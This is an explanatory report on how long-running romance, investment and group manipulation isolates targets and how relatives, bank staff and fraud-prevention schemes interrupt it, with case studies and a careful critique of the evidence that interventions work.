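# How families, bank staff and other third parties interrupt long-running manipulation

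## Long-running manipulation and the people who can interrupt it

Long-horizon manipulation is deceptive or exploitative influence that someone builds through a relationship over weeks, months or years. Its most familiar forms are romance fraud and investment fraud. Leaders of controlling groups and recruiters to violent movements also work this way, and some alleged and documented cases involve long exchanges with chatbots. The target is the person being manipulated, whether or not they have been harmed yet. A third party is anyone outside the relationship who could interrupt the manipulation, such as a sister, a friend, a bank teller, a shop worker or a police officer. More than 49,000 Americans reported losing a total of $1.3 billion to romance scams in 2025, according to Federal Trade Commission data cited in *‘I want to cry, I want to vomit’* (Linderman, 2026).

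### One fraud, from first message to last payment

Linderman's Associated Press article follows one target, Jean Booth, through interviews and more than 10,000 messages. Booth was 43, newly divorced and just out of a government job when a man calling himself Donnie Fanelli wrote to her on the dating site Match in January 2025. He said he was a paratrooper serving overseas and a widower with a small daughter, and three weeks later Booth had a tattoo for him.

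Outsiders were involved almost from the start. A friend who worked in information security ran a background check at Booth's request and found almost no trace of Donnie. Booth took this as good news because he had told her that special operations soldiers must stay hidden. Her best friend, whom she spoke to every morning, told her to be careful. In mid-February Donnie asked for money, saying that his daughter's nanny would otherwise abandon the child. Booth recognised the pattern and told him so. He berated her for doubting him until she apologised, and she sent $7,800.

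In March her sisters and friends urged her to stop talking to him. Donnie replied that the same people had supported her unhappy marriage, and she began to avoid them. She sent $3,500 for school fees, then $7,600 for repairs to a house they were going to share, then $3,000 for food and medicine. At some point in April, she had sent a total of $27,000.

Booth also found her best evidence in April. A woman she found through Donnie's Instagram account told her that he talked like a scammer and that his photos had appeared in many places. A paid image search then led Booth to wedding pictures of the real man in the photos. Donnie said that someone was misusing his photos. Booth had to leave her home on May 1, but she expected to move in with Donnie, so she had not looked for anywhere else to live. She sent another $9,000. Two days later she drove to an address Donnie had once given her when an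 electronic transfer failed, and met Elizabeth, who had believed for almost a year that she was his girlfriend. Elizabeth had been passing money on for him, and $11,500 from Booth had reached her account that day.

The two women compared notes for some days. Then Elizabeth changed her phone number, and Booth began to wonder whether Elizabeth had been a victim at all. In May Booth joined a ten-week support group and reported Donnie to the local police. She told him about neither and kept wishing him goodnight. She also made more payments, including her rent money, and sent the last $5,000 from a car park in Virginia in August. The contact ended only when Donnie drifted away, after 237 days, 10,449 messages and more than $90,000 in payments.

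Nearly everyone around Booth noticed what was happening, and several of them told her the truth. None of them had any control over the payments, and Linderman describes no bank or transfer firm questioning a payment.

### How it differs from persuasion, tricks and threats

Honest suitors, salespeople and missionaries also work through relationships, sometimes for months. What separates them from a manipulator is mostly how their claims stand up to checking, and what happens to the person who checks. Donnie treated every request for an address or a timestamped photo as a betrayal. (So do some honest but jealous partners, which is one reason outsiders hesitate.)

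A one-off trick needs the target to hold a single false belief for an hour or so. Soon after Booth's visit, a caller told Elizabeth that she had missed a court date, faced arrest and must buy $700 of gift cards at Walmart. The scam ended when the cashier told her to hang up. Months of similar advice had not persuaded Booth, because a manipulator in an ongoing relationship can prepare the target beforehand and answer whatever an outsider says.

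Open coercion works by threat, and its victims usually know that they are acting against their will. Manipulation is not always easy to separate from coercion in practice, since Donnie also told Booth that he might die overseas and that it would be her fault. But she could have walked away at any time, and for long stretches she half knew that he did not exist. Ally Armeson, whose organisation FightCybercrime.org supports victims, compares their position to being in a desert prison, where the prisoner sees the bars but thinks that what lies outside looks worse. If Armeson is right, proving that the suitor is fake solves only part of the problem.

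### What an outsider can do

A third party can notice what is happening, offer another account of events, block an action, or remain someone the target can return to. A bank can block a transaction without the target's agreement, while a sister usually cannot, though the target may still be able to turn to her a year later.

Manipulation is harder to notice than it looks in hindsight, because different people see different parts of it. In AARP's *How I Lost My Life Savings in 76 Days*, an 82-year-old retired sportswriter describes losing $271,000 to "Daisy", who first texted him apparently by mistake. His financial adviser of 20 years saw three withdrawals, which the sportswriter said were for a car, a daughter's business and a son-in-law who would manage the rest. His daughters saw Daisy's photographs but didn't know what he was telling the adviser, who knew nothing about Daisy.

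One of his daughters asked how he knew that Daisy was real, and later warned him that the money would be gone the moment he sent it. He dismissed his daughters' warnings, but he still had a relative he was willing to ask. The fraud ended when the fake trading site demanded $216,000 in "capital gains taxes" before it would release his profits, and he called a nephew, a software engineer, who looked at the account and quickly found that it was fake. Booth's friends had made it harder for her to ask someone she knew. She complained to Donnie of hearing from everyone "how stupid you are for loving someone you met on the internet".

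Blocking an action sometimes gives the victim enough time to recognise the manipulation. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6141203*, a decision by the British body that settles disputes between customers and financial firms, a man learned that his bank was freezing his account, confronted the fraudster soon afterwards and realised what had happened. In the Ombudsman's *DRN-5922437*, intervention failed. Halifax stopped a £20 payment by a customer, "Mr S", on 31 January 2024, called him into a branch and brought in the police, who spoke to him for over an hour. He kept to a story about building materials. Four days later a payment firm closed his account and told him that he was probably the victim of a scam. He went on paying by credit card and through a cryptocurrency exchange until July, and lost about £174,000. In chat logs, the fraudster dictated replies to a payment firm's questions.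 These are coached answers, false explanations that a manipulator gives the victim to repeat when staff or relatives ask questions.

These functions can work against one another. Mr S said he stopped trusting Halifax because the police had questioned him in front of other customers. The ombudsman doubted that this was the reason, since the fraudsters had already told Mr S not to trust the bank, but agreed that Halifax should pay him £225 for the distress.

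### Does stepping in work? A number and its comparison

For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that collects consumer complaints. 47% had not engaged with the fraudster, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had engaged and lost money. Among those who engaged, 20% said that an organisation had stepped in or tried to, and 51% of that group avoided loss. DeLiema and colleagues call this result promising, but the 51% figure is easy to misread.

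Of the people whom an organisation tried to help, 51% lost no money, which is slightly worse than the 57% among all respondents who engaged (30% of the sample engaged and lost nothing, while 23% engaged and lost money). *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis of the same survey, gives matching counts. In it, 719 people responded to the scam and 307 lost money, so 412, again 57%, did not. An organisation intervened for about 144 of the 719 (20%), and about 73 of those people (51%) kept their money. By subtraction, an estimated 339 of the 575 people for whom no organisation intervened, or 59%, also kept theirs.

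The gap between 51% and 59% almost certainly does not mean that intervention does harm. With only 144 people in the smaller group, chance could produce a gap of that size. Selection is a bigger problem. As DeLiema and colleagues point out, staff generally step in when someone is about to pay. A person who loses interest after two phone calls counts among the 57% but never meets a cashier. A fair comparison would be with people who reached the same counter with the same gift cards and were not questioned. If 90% of them would have paid, then saving 51% is a large achievement, but if only half would have paid, the staff achieved almost nothing. We cannot tell from the survey which is closer to the truth.

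The survey also provides little evidence about long relationships. Only 23 respondents had reported an investment scam, compared with hundreds of reports of tech-support scams and fake tax calls. More than 90,000 people were invited, but they did not include anyone who never recognised the fraud. In 2022, DeLiema and colleagues split the data by type of scam and found that an attempted intervention was associated with a lower chance of loss only in purchase scams, such as goods that never arrived. They found no such link in the category that includes romance and investment fraud, though in a sample this small that is weak evidence either way.

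The 2019 survey also found that, among people who engaged, those who chose not to discuss the offer with anyone lost money more often, as did those who had nobody to discuss it with. In the 2022 analysis, choosing not to talk was associated with loss in "opportunity" scams, which include romance and investment fraud, while having no one to talk to was associated with loss in threats and purchase scams. Talking may well protect people, although Booth and the sportswriter both talked to their families and still paid. The pattern could also arise because someone who already has doubts is more likely both to ask a friend and to pull out. Many fraudsters also order their targets to keep quiet, so a more skilful fraud could produce both the silence and the loss.

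The Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes a controlled experiment in which volunteers phoned people who had fallen for telemarketing fraud before and warned them about one of two scams. A control group received no warning. Two or four weeks later, a research assistant called members of every group and offered, as a mock scam, to help them get a government grant for a fee of $279. People who had received either warning were less likely to accept outright. A warning about the same scam worked only at two weeks, while a warning about a different scam still had an effect at four. This is decent evidence about calls from strangers, but it doesn't show whether a warning helps someone who is already months into a relationship with a scammer.

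To settle the question for long-running fraud, researchers would have to find people who are all about to make a payment, randomly assign them to different interventions, and track their money through every account for months. Leaving some of them without help would be hard to defend, but comparing two kinds of help is feasible. *Mental States* reports a field experiment on the Chinese payment platform Alipay in which 43,015 users in risky transactions saw one new warning, 153,470 saw another, and more than four million saw the standard one. There is so little public research of this kind that a committee report from the FTC, the US consumer-protection agency, calls for more research on measures other than messages to consumers.

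### Reading claims of "money saved"

Without such trials, programmes tend to report the money they have saved. The FBI's Operation Level Up contacts people who agents believe are currently being defrauded in cryptocurrency investment scams. In WMAR-2 News' *The FBI is calling*, an agent says that it reached over 5,000 people in its first 14 months and saved about $318 million that they "had planned to send". KTVU's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* gives 3,780 people and more than $225 million for 2025 alone. By April 2026 the totals were almost 9,000 people and $562 million, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests*. All three work out at roughly $60,000 a person. These savings are estimates of what people would otherwise have sent, which nobody can observe. The programme may well do a great deal of good even so, since more than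 three-quarters of the people it reached did not know they were being scammed.

How much money an intervention saved depends on what would have happened without it. The sportswriter's nephew may not have saved him exactly the $216,000 that the fraudsters had just demanded, because his savings were already gone and the loss he avoided depends on how much more he could have borrowed. The Financial Ombudsman Service faces the same question in legal form when it asks whether a loss would have happened even if the bank had done its job. In Mr S's case, it decided that the loss probably would have happened anyway.

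Money can also leave later by another route, which is called displacement. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5102058*, a bank refused to let "Mr H" send £400,000 to a cryptocurrency platform in June 2022 and called the police. Within days the same bank let him move money to his Co-operative Bank account, from which he paid the platform. He sent the fraudsters over £2 million in all, including some of his parents' money. A tally on the day of the refusal would have shown £400,000 saved. The later payment may also go to someone else. Within months of her last payment to Donnie, Booth sent $400 to another man she had met online, who had admitted to being a scammer.

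Firms sometimes stop genuine payments, which delays the customer, and may count them as prevented fraud unless somebody checks. Targets can also mistrust genuine interventions. One woman told WMAR-2 News that she thought an email from the FBI was a scam, and she went on to lose about $3 million.

The amount a bank says it saved by stopping payments can be much larger than the losses it prevented. Suppose a bank stops 100 payments of £10,000 each and announces that it saved £1 million. Twenty of the payments were genuine. Of the 80 people targeted by fraud, 30 would have backed out on their own, and another 25 pay the fraudster the following week from a different account. The bank therefore prevented 25 fraudulent payments, worth £250,000, and delayed 20 genuine ones.

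## Noticing that someone is being cut off from others

Isolation is a loss of contact or candour with outsiders that a manipulator causes or worsens. A target can stop being candid while staying in touch. The retired sportswriter who lost his savings to "Daisy" still talked to his daughters and his financial adviser, but he did not tell the adviser the truth. Loneliness that predates the manipulator is different from isolation, and relatives who confuse the two may suspect manipulation wrongly or fail to notice it.

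### Prisons, marriages and inboxes

In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, a study of "brainwashing" in China first published in 1961, the psychiatrist Lifton (1989) called milieu control, or the control of human communication, the most basic feature of such settings. It covers what a person sees, hears and reads, what they write and say to outsiders, and eventually what they admit to themselves. Lifton thought this control never becomes absolute, because outside information keeps getting in.

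Evan Stark, a sociologist who worked on domestic abuse, described coercive control as a continuing course of conduct by which one partner dominates the other through isolation, violence, intimidation and the regulation of everyday life. Stark wrote that victims try to keep "safety zones", such as a job or a friend's kitchen, where they can think about their options, and that abusers look for these places and cut victims off from them.

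*Understanding Romance Fraud* (Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards, 2018) found that romance fraud has much in common with domestic abuse, although a fraudster who never meets the target can't lock a door or take away the car keys. The study drew on interviews with 21 Australian victims, each of whom had lost at least A$10,000. Sixteen described psychological abuse, and their accounts together included eight of the nine types in an existing classification. The interviewers had not asked about abuse directly, so the true number may be higher.

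### How a manipulator removes outside checks

The steps overlap and their order varies, but romance fraudsters usually change the channel of communication early. *The abuse tactics fraudsters use to break the hearts and wallets*, published in The Conversation, explains that the Australian fraudsters quickly moved the conversation from the dating site to private email or messaging and presented this as becoming "exclusive" or "serious". Dating sites prohibit requests for money and their staff have some chance of spotting one, but nobody monitors a private inbox.

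Manipulators often need little pressure to keep a relationship secret, since many people are already shy about a new romance. One woman told her suitor that her children would kill her if they knew what she was doing. He answered that she was a grown woman and didn't have to do what her children said, which made hiding the relationship feel like independence. She later thought the secrecy had made things easier for him.

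The manipulator also takes up the target's time. For *The Scammers Persuasive Techniques Model*, Whitty (2013) interviewed 20 people deceived by fake suitors. One of them, "Judy", got an email every morning and exchanged messages for about two hours every night, and her children were used to seeing her absorbed in the computer. Whitty argues that such routines create a strong attachment. They also fill evenings when a friend might have phoned. One of the Australian suitors watched for the light that showed his target was online, and asked what she was doing there.

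Relatives will probably object at some point, so a careful manipulator prepares the target for it. Carter's *Inside Romance Frauds* includes part of an exchange between "Mandy" and a supposed boxing promoter called "Avery". Mandy wrote that she would not send another penny. Her family and friends, whom she had known for between 20 and 60 years, were horrified that she had already sent £6,000. Avery replied two minutes later that, as he had told her many times, friends are jealous and will say anything to break up a relationship and "make you lonely forever". Two days later he claimed to be the only man who loved her. The fraud lasted six months and cost her £60,000.

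Carter points out that Avery presented her friends' concern to Mandy as jealousy. Avery's reminder that he had predicted their reaction also weakens their warnings. If Mandy believes her friends would object to any man, she learns nothing about Avery from their objection, and each new warning makes him look more perceptive.

Religious groups can do the same thing with doctrine. In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark (not the Stark who wrote about domestic abuse) studied a small American group that belonged to what became known as the Unification Church. *Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) quotes a newly converted soldier whose mother had called him a fanatic and written that she prayed he would see the fruitlessness of his path. At first this hurt him more than anything ever had, but then he decided that he now understood a little of the rejection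 his "beloved Master" had suffered.

The remaining step is to give the target somewhere else to belong. For members of the group that Lofland and Stark observed, the highest priority was getting new believers to move into their shared houses. One woman who found the ideas interesting kept her own flat through 11 months of pressure. Within two months of moving in, she went from lukewarm belief to total dedication, and she later returned to Germany as a missionary. The Hare Krishna movement expects its converts to stop spending time with outsiders, according to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Affective Commitment*, and converts name warmth and friendship among the devotees as a major attraction.

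An online fraudster cannot offer a victim somewhere to live, but can invent other people for the victim to talk to. Another of Whitty's interviewees, "Jane", had spoken so often to "Jim", a diplomat in her suitor's story, that she considered him a friend, and she still missed him at the time of the interview. She agreed that it had felt like the two of them against the world, and said this was why she kept helping the suitor.

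### Is isolation the central tactic?

*Distort, Extort, Deceive and Exploit* (Carter, 2021) lists isolation among the key tactics of romance fraud, along with false information planted early and visceral language. The stronger claim that isolation makes all the rest possible would imply that people with close friends and family are hard to deceive, and that a target who starts talking to outsiders again will soon be free.

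The cases don't fit this very well. Mandy told friends of 60 years what was going on and still lost most of her money. Most of Whitty's interviewees said they had dismissed a warning from a friend or relative that they were being duped. Jean Booth kept paying for months after joining a support group and going to the police. Sometimes the manipulator wins over the outsider instead. "Ann", also in Whitty's study, had a friend who was sceptical until the suitor sent a huge box of flowers, two boxes of chocolates and a teddy bear. The friend then said she could no longer deny that he was genuine, and Ann began to send money.

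A woman whose sister talks her out of a scam in the second week is unlikely to end up in a study of fraud victims, so such studies underrepresent people whom close ties protected. Only four of Whitty's 20 interviewees had lost no money. The interviews show that close ties often fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often those ties protect people.

Studies of religious conversion give a broader view, although conversion is not in itself manipulation. Lofland and Stark thought that full conversion required seven conditions, including that ties outside the group were absent or "neutralised". They classified 21 people as converts by mid-1963 and had full information on 15, all of whom fitted the model. But they built the model from those same people, so the fit is a weak test of it.

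In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested that model on Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement whose American members chant and recruit but mostly live in their own homes. Snow took part in the movement for a year and a half, and they drew a random sample of 504 members' testimonies from its newspaper. In 82% of these, the member had joined through someone they already knew. Membership also seemed to improve relations with family, colleagues and classmates. Members learned to blame themselves for old quarrels, and the movement told them to look after their friendships because every friend was a possible recruit.

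I would put less weight on the 82% than Snow and Phillips do. Having a friend inside a movement is weak evidence of how someone gets on with friends outside it, and Lofland and Stark had also found that converts joined through people they knew. Their group's first American convert was followed by two of her neighbours, one neighbour's husband and the husband's workmate. The newspaper was also partly a recruiting tool, so it was unlikely to print many stories about estranged parents. Even so, the observations from inside the movement make it hard to argue that a group must cut people off to convert them. Snow and Phillips suggest that groups have more reason to cut people off if members live communally or the public regards the group as peculiar.

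*What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion* (Greil and Rudy, 1984) compared ten case studies and also found that some of the seven conditions apply only in certain kinds of group. It set apart two conditions, emotional bonds and intensive interaction with members. Together, these studies suggest that the new relationship matters more than the loss of old ones. Isolation is common and probably helps the manipulator, but calling it central overstates its role.

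A recruit's existing relationships can still decide whether they convert. Lofland and Stark describe conversion as "nip-and-tuck" when the recruit was attached to an outsider who was physically present and knew what was happening. Most converts had nobody like that. One recruit who did was a newly married student whose wife came to meetings and was plainly embarrassed by them. One night he rushed in before prayers and announced in tears that he was finished with the group. He had chosen his wife over the group, though he still thought its message was probably true and needed several more months to stop believing it.

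### Galanter's workshops

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter measured this kind of choice in *Psychological Induction Into the Large Group*, published in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 1980. He studied 104 people who attended Unification Church recruitment workshops in the United States. About 74 of them (71%) left after the first two days, about 21 stayed longer and then dropped out, and nine (9%) joined.

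Galanter found that the joiners and the late dropouts held the church's beliefs to a similar degree and were similarly attached to the group, but the joiners had weaker ties to people outside it. This comparison is more useful than one between members and the general public, because everyone in it had chosen to stay after the first two days. It supports the idea that ties to people outside a group can keep someone who is already drawn to it from joining.

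It doesn't prove that idea. With only nine joiners, a few different answers could have changed the result, and the study could easily have missed a real difference in belief. Guests weren't randomly assigned strong or weak family ties, so something else, such as a recent move or a long depression, might explain both the weak ties and the decision to join. People who have nearly decided to join may also start to describe their families less warmly. Even if weak outside ties did make people more likely to join, the result doesn't show that the church had weakened those ties.

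The 71% figure matters as much as the 9%. Galanter later described a workshop where the mix of members and guests in each small discussion group let the leaders suppress doubts, often before anyone had voiced them. This was milieu control on a modest scale, and most guests went home. Relatives who hear that someone has attended one such weekend should not assume they have lost that person.

### Loneliness that was there before

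Many of the people Lofland and Stark met were already on their own. Some had recently moved or had fallen out with distant families. "Lester", a graduate student, was well known in local religious circles but had no close friends there. Such people could drop out of ordinary society without anyone noticing, and the group had no need to isolate them. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse*, a survey of Italian psychologists, also lists weak support networks and periods of transition among the circumstances that can draw people into abusive groups.

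Researchers disagree about how much social isolation matters in romance fraud. Carter (2024), in *The Language of Romance Crimes*, cites work linking it to continued contact with a known or suspected fraudster. But Carter, who analyses messages from 30 cases, argues that the crime doesn't require a vulnerable person, only a criminal and a person who receives the message. Both can be right, since loneliness could raise the risk without being necessary. *Mapping Romance Fraud Research*, a review of 41 papers, describes the findings on who becomes a victim as mixed. It also reports that the fraud itself may leave people more isolated, and that many hide what happened out of embarrassment. If a relative first notices the withdrawal late on, the cause may be shame rather than the fraudster's orders.

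The best way to tell whether someone was already lonely or is being isolated is to find out whether they lost touch with friends before or after the new person appeared. If a man stopped seeing friends after his wife died and met someone online a year later, the new partner did not cause his loneliness but may be exploiting it. Removing that partner would leave him with nobody, so he is likely to need company at least as much as evidence of manipulation. If he saw his friends every week until the new partner appeared, he may still be able to go back to them.

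### Signs, and what else could explain them

Most of what we know about warning signs comes from people who turned out to be victims, so we don't know how often the same signs occur in honest relationships. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 1,000 new online relationships are frauds, and that people keep 80% of the fraudulent relationships secret but only 20% of the honest ones. That makes 16 secret frauds and 196 secret honest relationships, so a relative who treated secrecy as proof of fraud would be wrong about 12 times out of 13.

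It is more useful to know who wanted the secrecy. *Romance Fraud*, which Gatie wrote for a British domestic violence charity, lists phrases that fraudsters typically use, including "our secret" and "don't mention it to anyone". A woman who says she'd rather not talk about her new boyfriend may just be private, but there is more reason to worry if she says he asked her not to.

The table lists signs that a relative or colleague might see, alongside ordinary explanations for them. The pairings are based on judgement, and nobody has tested them as a screening tool.

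| What you might notice | Innocent explanation | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls and visits drop off | A new relationship, a demanding job, depression | Has the person withdrawn from everyone, or mainly from those who asked questions? When did it start? |
| Constant messaging, and distress when no reply comes | Early infatuation, or worry about someone who is ill | Does the other person demand explanations for time spent offline or with friends? |
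| Vagueness about who the partner is or how they met | A wish for privacy, or a family that has been unkind about earlier partners | Who asked for the secrecy? Does anyone outside the relationship know the details? |
| New complaints that relatives are jealous or hostile | A real quarrel, or relatives who really are hostile | Did the complaint exist before the new relationship? Would a neutral cousin recognise it? |
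| All new friends come from one group or through one person | A move, a new faith, recovery from addiction | Can the person see old friends without asking permission? Can outsiders visit? |
| The partner cancels every meeting | Distance, illness, military service, shyness | Will the partner meet a relative in person? Do the reasons for cancelling hold up? |
| Unexplained shortage of money | Debt, job loss, gambling, a generous gift | Has any money gone to someone the person has never met, or to a group that discourages questions? |

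Depression is probably the easiest of these to mistake for manipulation. A depressed person often gives up both hobbies and old friends without taking up anything new, whereas a target of manipulation may be cheerful and busy and avoid only the people who have expressed doubts. This is a rough guide, because a target can also be depressed.

Before acting, it helps to compare notes with someone who sees a different part of the person's life. A single phone call between the sportswriter's daughters and his adviser might have exposed the contradictions in what he told them. Relatives should also examine their own reasons for alarm. Robbins notes in *Constructing cultist mind control* that close-knit groups disturb parents by acting as substitute families and by ending the careers the parents had expected. A woman who has joined a strict religious order and writes home every month has upset her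 parents' plans but has not necessarily been manipulated.

The simplest check is to ask the person, in private and without accusing anyone, how things are going and whether they would introduce you to their partner. One refusal means little, but several refusals with changing excuses, together with money going out, are a much stronger warning sign. These checks should not delay a call to the bank when a large payment is about to leave, or to the police when someone is in physical danger. If the partner may be violent, relatives should not test their suspicions by confronting the partner, who may retaliate against the target.

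## Stopping a payment at the bank

Bank staff often have the last chance to interrupt a fraud before the money leaves. An intervention usually starts with a software alert or a teller's suspicion. Staff then talk to the customer privately, pause the payment, call a specialist or the police, decide whether to release the payment, and follow up.

### From suspicion to follow-up

AARP, the American organisation for people over 50, describes a successful intervention at a Fifth Third branch in Columbus, Ohio. A woman in her sixties came in visibly shaken and asked for $15,000 in cash to buy her husband a boat. She would not accept a cashier's check or wire transfer, and she had never made a request like this before. The manager, India Pitts, took her into a private office.

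Pitts asked about the boat, and the woman could give no details. The money stayed in the account while they talked, so Pitts did not have to refuse anything yet. After 20 minutes the woman began to explain that a county sheriff had phoned to say she had missed jury duty and faced arrest. She was to pay a bond by feeding the cash into a cryptocurrency machine at a local store.

Pitts asked the woman why the police would want that, and put her in touch with the bank's fraud department and the local police. She also asked her to fetch her phone from the car, because the caller had been on hold on it for 40 minutes. The woman then began to see that something was wrong, though she was not fully convinced until she visited a police station.

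When a customer insists on paying, staff must make the payment, refuse it or place a temporary hold. A temporary hold is a delay or block that a firm or the police impose because they suspect exploitation. Local law determines what staff may do.

The woman couldn't remember what she had told the callers, so the bank opened new accounts for her and set up alerts. Staff elsewhere have left notes on customers' accounts to warn colleagues at other branches, according to Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works*. In Britain, the police can also alert banks to customers who might be especially susceptible to fraud. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, counts 741 such alerts in 2025.

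The Ohio fraud had probably begun that same day. Someone eight months into a false romance may arrive at the bank with coached answers and nobody waiting on the phone, so the same 20 minutes might not uncover the fraud.

### What staff and software can see

A teller can see whether a customer is frightened and who has come with them. In April 2025, two customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 for guttering went back to their British bank because the roofers wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them and were waiting outside. An employee called the police, who arrested both people in the roofers' van. But a teller usually can't see the customer's messages or their accounts at other banks.

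A specialist on the phone can ask follow-up questions with the payment history on screen, but can't tell who else is in the room. Customers also have good reason to distrust such a call, since fraudsters often pretend to be the bank. Some fraudsters pose as police officers and recruit the victim for an "undercover operation" against branch staff, which gives the victim a reason to lie to the teller too.

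Software can compare the amount and payee of every app payment with the customer's past behaviour, and some systems also analyse how the customer is using the device. The bank can then show a warning, block the payment or have an employee call the customer. But the software can't detect that a customer is shaking, and the first payments in a long fraud are often too small to look unusual.

The table covers authorised push payment (APP) fraud in Britain, in which a fraudster tricks the account holder into sending the money. The counts and losses for 2025 come from UK Finance, and the averages are calculated from them.

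| How the customer paid | Fraudulent payments | Losses | Average payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Branch | 5,289 | £35.8 million | £6,800 |
| Telephone banking | 3,644 | £20.3 million | £5,600 |
| Internet banking | 100,083 | £218.5 million | £2,200 |
| Mobile banking | 410,417 | £301.8 million | £740 |

Branches accounted for 1% of the fraudulent payments in the table and 6% of the losses. The table includes only payments that got through, so it can't show which channel is best at stopping fraud.

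### The Banking Protocol

UK Finance, National Trading Standards and local police forces launched the Banking Protocol, which trains branch staff at banks, building societies, credit unions and the Post Office to recognise warning signs and make an emergency call to the police. In 2025, staff made 12,034 calls, which led to 136 arrests and, by UK Finance's count, stopped the theft of £58.8 million. Since the scheme began, the totals are more than 81,000 calls, 1,662 arrests and £433 million.

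That works out at about £4,900 a call in 2025, a little below the average of £5,300 since launch. Police made one arrest for every 88 calls in 2025, which is not surprising because few romance fraudsters wait near the bank. UK Finance does not report how many calls concerned genuine payments.

British customers lost £576.4 million to APP fraud in 2025, roughly ten times the £58.8 million that the Protocol is said to have saved. The two figures measure different things, so they don't show what share of APP fraud the scheme stops. The £576.4 million is money that customers sent and banks later confirmed as stolen, including £75.6 million from businesses. The £58.8 million is an estimate of what customers would otherwise have lost, and it can include cash withdrawals and card payments, which are not APP fraud. The roofers, for instance, had taken their earlier payments on a card machine. A customer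 could also appear in both totals if bank staff stop them in March and they pay through another bank in April.

The £35.8 million lost through branches is a slightly closer comparison. If all of the £58.8 million would otherwise have been transferred in branches, staff would have stopped 62% of attempted APP fraud at the counter. That figure is surely too high, for the same reasons, but the scheme may matter a good deal inside branches even though the amount it stops is small compared with the national total.

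Most targets never go to a branch. Mobile and internet banking accounted for 98% of the fraudulent payments and 90% of the losses. Romance fraud is particularly hard to stop in a branch because it involves an average of 9.7 payments per case, the most of any authorised push payment (APP) fraud, and few people would visit a branch to send the typical amount of about £640.

A bank can bring some online customers into the branch. Halifax did this with Mr S, without success. Sending more online alerts to a branch would help the scheme reach more customers but take a lot of staff time.

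### BankSafe and the half-million-dollar customer

The best-known study of branch training is the pilot of BankSafe, AARP's one-hour online course for frontline staff. Trainees play a bank teller who follows the story of an older customer. AARP piloted the course in 2018 with 1,816 employees at nearly 500 branches of 82 American banks and credit unions. Virginia Tech's Center for Gerontology compared staff who took the course with staff who did not. Over six months, employees who took the course each saved customers an average of $865, compared with $70 for those who did not, according to AARP's *Incidence of Financial Exploitation Greatly Declines with BankSafe Training*.

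Institutions signed up for the pilot, so they were probably more interested in the problem than most. AARP calls the untrained employees a control group, but neither its summaries nor Virginia Tech's *AARP BankSafe Research Report* page mentions random assignment. If managers chose who took the course, they may have picked their keenest staff. AARP says the difference held regardless of earlier training, which addresses one possible imbalance between the groups. Jilenne Gunther, who co-wrote the study, also runs the programme.

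Only about 1,040 of the 1,800 or so employees seem to have taken the course, though Next Avenue's article gives the impression that all of them did. Trained staff saved $900,915 in total, which at $865 each makes about 1,040 people. Untrained staff saved $54,384, which at $70 each makes about 780, for a combined total of roughly 1,820. AARP's claim that trained staff saved 16 times as much money therefore partly reflects the larger size of their group, so the 12-fold difference per employee is a fairer comparison.

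Even that depends heavily on one case. Next Avenue lists among the results a customer who avoided losing $500,000 to a con artist. If the total includes this customer, as the list implies, that one case accounts for 55% of everything the trained group saved. It can't belong to the untrained group, which saved barely a tenth of $500,000 in total. Without this case, trained employees saved about $385 each, or 5.5 times as much as untrained employees. If the same customer had gone to an untrained branch and a teller there had stopped the payment, untrained employees would have saved more, about $710 each compared with $385.

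The number of incidents is less sensitive to one rich customer. Trained staff reported more than four times as many suspected cases as untrained staff. But training people to report suspicions should produce more reports whether or not the suspicions are right, so it would help to know how many proved correct.

The pilot also has limited relevance to manipulation by strangers who build a relationship online. AARP's *Bank Tellers Can Help Fight Financial Exploitation, Study Finds* reports that most of the training concerns perpetrators the victim knows, and that a family member was responsible in 70% of the halted cases. Some of those relatives may well have manipulated the customer for years, which staff should keep in mind before calling a relative for help.

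BankSafe probably still does some good. An hour of an employee's time costs little, and a bank would recover that cost even if the course caused only a small part of that $385. AARP now estimates the savings since 2019 at nearly $300 million, a larger claim that needs more caution. The estimate rests partly on the average losses prevented in the Virginia Tech study, so the $500,000 customer may still be inflating it.

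### Do warnings from a bank work?

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of domestic APP fraud, up to £85,000 a claim, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, found that firms had responded with better monitoring, more specific warnings, payment holds and specialist teams. Staff stressed the need to talk directly to customers in risky cases, which they called "breaking the spell".

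Frontier Economics estimates that the value of APP fraud over Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, was 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023. UK Finance, however, recorded a 19% rise in APP losses in 2025. UK Finance says the figures differ because it counts a fraud when the bank closes the claim, which may be long after the payment, while Frontier Economics counts it when the customer pays.

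The 21% is weak evidence about long-running manipulation. To keep the comparison fair, Frontier Economics counted only losses that victims reported within six months. Data from Refundee, a firm that represents fraud victims, suggest that people take as long as 18 months on average to report an investment scam. The rules also applied to every firm at once, which left no comparison group. Nobody can separate the effect of warnings from that of phone calls or tighter checks on the accounts that receive stolen money. Some of the fraud may have moved to international payments, which the rules do not cover. Losses through those payments rose from about £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025.

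Trends in losses differ by type of fraud. Losses to criminals posing as the police or bank staff fell from £137.3 million in 2021 to £55.5 million in 2025, and UK Finance attributes much of the fall to advertising campaigns and warnings during payment. Over the same period, losses to investment fraud rose from £171.7 million to £221.5 million and losses to romance fraud from £30.9 million to £39.2 million, both record highs.

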